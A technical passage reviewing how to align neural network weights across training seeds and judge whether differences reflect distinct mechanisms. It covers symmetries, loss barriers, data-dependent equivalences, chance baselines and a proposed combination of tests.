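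Much of the disagreement may again come from the choice of coordinates. Individual unstable features differ between runs, but together they span similar subspaces. The study reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The other 80 features recurred almost perfectly across seeds, but those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe the plane about equally well. Comparing subspaces avoids counting these alternatives as differences. The study does not claim that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

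Methods that decompose weights instead of activations can also give different results from different seeds. Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another, and trains them so that few pieces are needed for any input. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, cite results for full decompositions of one small language model from different seeds. The best-matching pieces had average cosine similarities of only 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for the directions they read. When Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only what the model uses to complete "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", the decompositions from two seeds agreed much more closely, especially on the directions that the pieces read.

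## What the difference left after alignment can mean

Two networks' weights can still differ after alignment for at least five reasons. The search may have stopped at a local optimum or left out a symmetry. The weights that differ may hardly affect the output, or may affect it only for inputs the network never receives. The networks may also use different mechanisms. Several of these explanations can hold for the same pair, and the size of the difference does not show which, but each explanation also predicts something else that can be measured.

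| Explanation | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete search | A better alignment exists | Recover a planted symmetry from a noisy copy, and try alignments borrowed from related networks |
| Omitted symmetry | Including the symmetry shrinks the difference, more than it does for unrelated networks | Convert both networks to a standard form that removes the symmetry |
| Unimportant weights | Putting B's aligned weights into A hardly changes A's output, even for unusual inputs | Make the replacement one layer at a time |
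| Agreement only on the data | The same replacement changes A's output for unusual inputs but not for ordinary ones | Measure weight error only in directions that the activations use |
| Different mechanisms | Ablations, or changes to the input, affect the two networks differently | Compare with runs that share a start, using measurements that need no alignment |

The replacement test only makes sense once the alignment search is known to work, because badly aligned weights would disrupt the output whether or not the two models share mechanisms.

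### Incomplete searches and omitted symmetries

A search can miss a good alignment. Reusing an alignment found for other versions of the same networks tests for this more realistically than planting a known symmetry does. Sharma and colleagues found two such misses in image networks. They trained pairs of networks for 150 epochs, or passes through the training data, and weight matching failed on versions saved before about epoch 80. But a permutation found at the end of training also worked on the earlier versions, with error barriers of 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with about 70 for unaligned networks. They also pruned the networks by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. Reusing the permutation from the full networks worked better than matching the pruned ones directly.

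With three or more networks, the consistency check for closed loops can also help choose among candidate alignments. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) used this method to align data from different people's brains, where different starting points led to different rotations, some poor. For each pair of people, it chose among the candidates by comparing the direct rotation $A$ with the rotation $B$ obtained by going through a third person, using the score $\operatorname{tr}(A^\top B)/d$, which is 1 for identical rotations and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

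Alignment that omits a symmetry can leave a difference of any size. For example, a network with one ReLU neuron that outputs $x$ for positive $x$ could have incoming and outgoing weights of 10 and 0.1, or of 0.1 and 10. Permutation alone cannot change either pair, and averaging the two pairs gives weights of 5.05 and 5.05, which output about $25.5x$. Zhao and colleagues used continuous symmetries to construct cases in which the barrier has no upper limit.

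In *Latent States in Neural Networks*, Guan (2026) trained small classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and aligned them by permutation, without removing rescaling. Distance in weight space predicted how well classifiers transferred between periods, with a rank correlation of −0.62, but differences in how common each class was predicted it better, at −0.88. Guan suggests that leftover rescaling may have inflated the weight distances.

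Scaling each ReLU neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length would remove this scaling freedom without a search. Adding more transformations to the search is a weaker control, because a more flexible search also brings unrelated networks closer together.

### Weights that hardly matter

McCann's unused heads are one example of weights that differ without affecting behaviour. Another comes from Ito and colleagues, whose permutations lowered the barriers between image networks without bringing the weights much closer:

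| Network and dataset | Reduction in weight distance | Excess loss of the average |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 6.6% | 0.04 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.17 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 17.9% | −0.18 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 20.3% | −0.03 |

If the aligned networks were close enough together, the slope and curvature of the loss would predict the barrier between them. For VGG11, this prediction was 2.96, far above the measured 0.04, so closeness cannot explain the low barrier. The barrier was low because the alignment matched the directions with the most influence on the output.

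Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that removing the smallest individual weights before matching did not affect alignment quality, while removing weights at random lowered it.

### Weights that agree only on the data

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies weight changes that preserve a network's function only on the inputs it receives. Suppose a neuron has three inputs and the third always equals the sum of the first two, so the data lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Let the neuron's incoming weights be (2, 2, 0) in network A and (0, 0, 2) in network B.

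| Input | Does it occur in the data? | Neuron in A | Neuron in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| (4, −1, 3) | Yes | 6 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 0) | No | 6 | 0 |

The two weight vectors are perpendicular, so no rescaling turns one into the other. But the neurons give the same outputs on all the data, because the vectors differ by (2, 2, −2), which is perpendicular to the plane containing the data. Adding any multiple of (1, 1, −1) to either weight vector also leaves the outputs on the data unchanged.

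Different seeds can easily produce such a difference. Each step of plain gradient descent changes a neuron's incoming weights by a linear combination of its inputs, which have no component along (1, 1, −1), so the weights' component in that direction keeps its random initial value. Weight decay would gradually shrink this component, and Adam can change it by scaling each coordinate's step separately.

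A better error measure would ignore these directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over the data. The average squared difference between the two neurons' inputs to the ReLU function is

$$(w_A-w_B)^\top\,\Sigma\,(w_A-w_B),$$

which is zero here, although the squared distance between the weights is 12. For a whole layer, the corresponding measure is $\lVert (W_A-W_B)\,\Sigma^{1/2}\rVert^2$, with $\Sigma$ taken from A's activations and $W_B$ already aligned. The measure has a drawback of its own, since it gives little weight to directions that are rare in the data but important when they occur.

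In McCann's bracket-matching network, the input vectors span at most 15 of 64 dimensions, so each row of the first layer's query, key and value matrices can change in at least 49 dimensions without affecting the layer's output. McCann does not report how many dimensions the activations span in the second feed-forward layer, where the weight errors were largest.

### Networks whose neurons keep fixed roles

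If only exact symmetries mattered, removing them should make each neuron take the same role in every run. Bürgin and colleagues tested this using layers with weights

$$W_{\text{eff}} = F + D\odot W.$$

$F$ and $D$ are random but identical in every run, and training changes only $W$. In one design, $D$ is a mask of zeros and ones that selects which weights are trained, and $F$ sets the rest. Each neuron has a different mask, so swapping two neurons is no longer a symmetry.

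When inputs are correlated, a neuron can often recover a masked input from the inputs it can use. Bürgin and colleagues give an example with inputs $(a, \varepsilon a, b, \varepsilon b)$, where one neuron can use only the first and fourth inputs and another only the second and third. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the first neuron needs a weight of 100 to read $b$, while the second needs a weight of only 1. Training that favours small weights will therefore tend to assign $b$ to the second neuron in every run. If $\varepsilon = 1$, both neurons can read $b$ with a weight of 1, and which one does so depends on the seed.

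Bürgin and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with 20 inputs. They copied each of two random numbers to between 1 and 10 positions and set the remaining inputs to zero. A random mask made each weight trainable with 15% probability and fixed the others at zero. Networks trained from different seeds could be averaged without alignment when each number appeared once, but had a high barrier between them when each appeared ten times. A neuron's chance of receiving a given number through a trainable weight rises from 15% with one copy to about 80% with ten, so with ten copies the masks hardly distinguish the neurons.

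Large fixed weights give neurons more stable roles, because two neurons can exchange roles only if their trained weights make up for the difference between their fixed ones. For $m$ neurons and data with $k$ dimensions, Bürgin and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the smallest such difference is at least of order

$$\sigma_F\sqrt{k}\;m^{-2/k},$$

where $\sigma_F$ is the typical size of the fixed weights. For 64 neurons and $\sigma_F = 1$, this expression is about 0.02 with 2 dimensions, 1.0 with 8 and 4.4 with 32. In experiments of this size, averaging two networks without alignment lowered training accuracy by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points respectively.

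On MNIST, averaging without alignment worked for fully connected networks with large fixed weights, but not for standard networks or for masked ones whose fixed weights were zero. On CIFAR-10, large fixed weights helped ResNets less. After activation matching, all the designs had reasonably low barriers. Removing the exact permutation symmetry from the architecture therefore did not remove the need for alignment.

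Averaging without alignment works best when the neurons keep their roles and the trained weights are small compared with the fixed ones. Most ReLU neurons then switch on for the same inputs all along the line between two networks, so each layer's output changes almost linearly. But small trained weights limit what the networks can learn, since their features stay close to the random ones they started with. The success of such averages is not evidence that ordinary training gives neurons consistent roles.

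### Different mechanisms

One way to look for different mechanisms in two networks is to change the input and compare how their predictions respond. For example, changing the background of a photograph might alter one classifier's answer but not another's. According to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), a 2023 study characterised a network's mechanisms by the input transformations that leave its predictions unchanged.

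Zhao and colleagues cite this study, by Lubana and colleagues, as evidence that image networks rely on different attributes of the input when no low-loss line connects them. They also cite Juneja and colleagues, who found a similar result for fine-tuned language models. Fine-tuned versions of one model largely share their coordinates, so a loss barrier between them is better evidence of different mechanisms than a barrier between models trained from different seeds.

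Networks that respond differently to the same change compute different functions, but networks with different mechanisms can still respond similarly. For example, the Clock and Pizza algorithms for modular addition can give the same answers.

### A scale for the remaining difference

Even if the search for an alignment were perfect, the remaining difference would need a baseline. One baseline is how far apart networks end up when they start from the same weights. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained an image network partway, made two copies, and continued training them with different data orders. Sharma and colleagues report that the copies stayed linearly connected if they split after about 3% of training for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, or 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Copies that split earlier ended up with large barriers between them.

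Two copies of a network can end up separated by a large barrier even when they train on the same data in the same order. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two such copies of an image network after slightly changing one copy's initial weights. Changing a single weight was enough, though the same change 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. Weight matching did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions, but acknowledge that a better search might align them.

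*Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) made the equivalent comparison for GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters. Two runs were identical for 199 of 9,536 steps, then differed in one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch. At the end of training, their weights were 44.1% as far apart as those of models from different seeds, but the loss barrier between them was only 3.0% as high. Two models' weights can therefore end up far apart without a large loss barrier between them.

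The roughly 15-fold gap between these percentages could be much smaller after alignment. Speck and Shepard call it a lower bound because the models from different seeds were not aligned, which inflated the distance between them. But alignment would also lower the barrier between seeds, often by much more than the distance. A roughly tenfold reduction in the barrier, like the one Theus and colleagues achieved for small GPT-2 models, would raise the 3.0% to about 30%.

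At the other end of the scale is the similarity that the search for an alignment creates by chance, which can be measured by aligning two untrained networks. This similarity depends heavily on how much freedom the search has. For two large, unrelated random square matrices, the best rotation of one gives a cosine similarity of about 0.75. If one rotation has to fit all the attention and feed-forward matrices of the six-layer example transformer, the similarity is only about 0.10. Also pairing neurons and rotating the coordinates inside heads would raise it.

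Random initial weights lack the few large singular values that training can produce, so this baseline may be too low. A stricter baseline would keep each trained matrix's singular values and randomise its singular vectors.

When an alignment method uses training data, even the average of two untrained networks can perform better than chance. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022), Benzing, Schug and colleagues trained two networks, found the permutation that matched their features, and applied it to the initial weights. The average of those initial weights performed above chance. The team also found suitable permutations from gradients, without training the networks.

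The baseline must also repeat any selection made in the original search. If the original search keeps the best of 32 starts, the search on untrained networks should too. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) included the selection step in its baseline when matching networks to human similarity judgments. Its alignment kept the best of 500 attempts, so it estimated chance by taking the best of 500 random matchings and repeating this 1,000 times.

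For activations, shuffling how inputs are paired between the two models gives a similar baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses this baseline as the zero point for similarity scores. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also picks the best-matching layers again after each shuffle.

With both ends measured, one can place an error $q$ between separately trained networks on a common scale:

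$$\text{score} = \frac{q_{\text{chance}}-q_{\text{seeds}}}{q_{\text{chance}}-q_{\text{shared start}}}.$$

A score of 0 means the networks are no more alike than unrelated networks after the same alignment search, and 1 means they are as alike as runs with a shared start. For weights, each error should first be divided by the mean square of the weights, since trained and untrained weights differ in size. Suppose the resulting error between seeds is 1.0. If the chance value is 1.8 and the shared-start value is 0.8, the score is 0.8. If the chance value is 1.1 and the shared-start value is 0.1, the same error gives a score of 0.1.

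The result depends on when the shared-start runs split, so the split point has to be reported too. The stability of these runs also doesn't predict whether networks trained from separate seeds can be aligned. Sharma and colleagues found some image networks that stayed connected when trained from a shared initialisation but that neither weight nor activation matching could align across seeds, and others for which the reverse was true.

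### Why no single number can decide universality

A fixed limit on weight error, such as McCann's, is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the weights. McCann describes the limit of 0.001 as roughly one part in 100 of typical weight magnitudes, which can be read in two ways. If the squared error is a hundredth of the mean squared weight, then the mean squared weight is about 0.1, and an error of 0.28 is larger than the 0.2 expected between unrelated matrices. If the square root of the error is a hundredth of a typical weight, then the mean squared weight is about 10, and 0.28 is less than 3% of it.

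Measuring the error relative to the size of the weights would resolve this ambiguity, but it would still include weights that don't affect the model's outputs on the data. Kwok and colleagues found little or no correlation between weight distance and loss barriers in fine-tuned language models. Thresholds for other measurements have different weaknesses. Models can produce matching outputs using different algorithms, the wrong pairing can still give a low barrier, and ablation effects can be highly correlated but differ in size.

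A combination of measurements could support a much stronger conclusion:

1. Compare outputs on ordinary, unfamiliar and deliberately altered inputs.
2. Check that the search recovers a planted symmetry when the copy has realistic noise.
3. Measure the remaining weight error on the directions that the activations use, and place it between the chance and shared-start values.
4. Replace parts of one network with the aligned parts of the other, and measure the effect on the output.
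5. Ablate corresponding parts in both networks and compare the size of the effects on each kind of output, using inputs that played no role in the alignment.

If replacements preserve the output and ablation effects agree about as well as they do between runs with a shared start, the two networks probably use the same mechanism at the level of the parts tested. If the search passes its planted test but the ablation effects disagree under every pairing, the networks at least divide the computation differently among their parts. Whether that counts as a different mechanism depends on the level of description, as it did for networks C and D.

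Universality also concerns more than one pair of networks. Even if ten independently trained networks all used the same mechanism, up to about 26% of all such networks could still use a different one, at 95% confidence.
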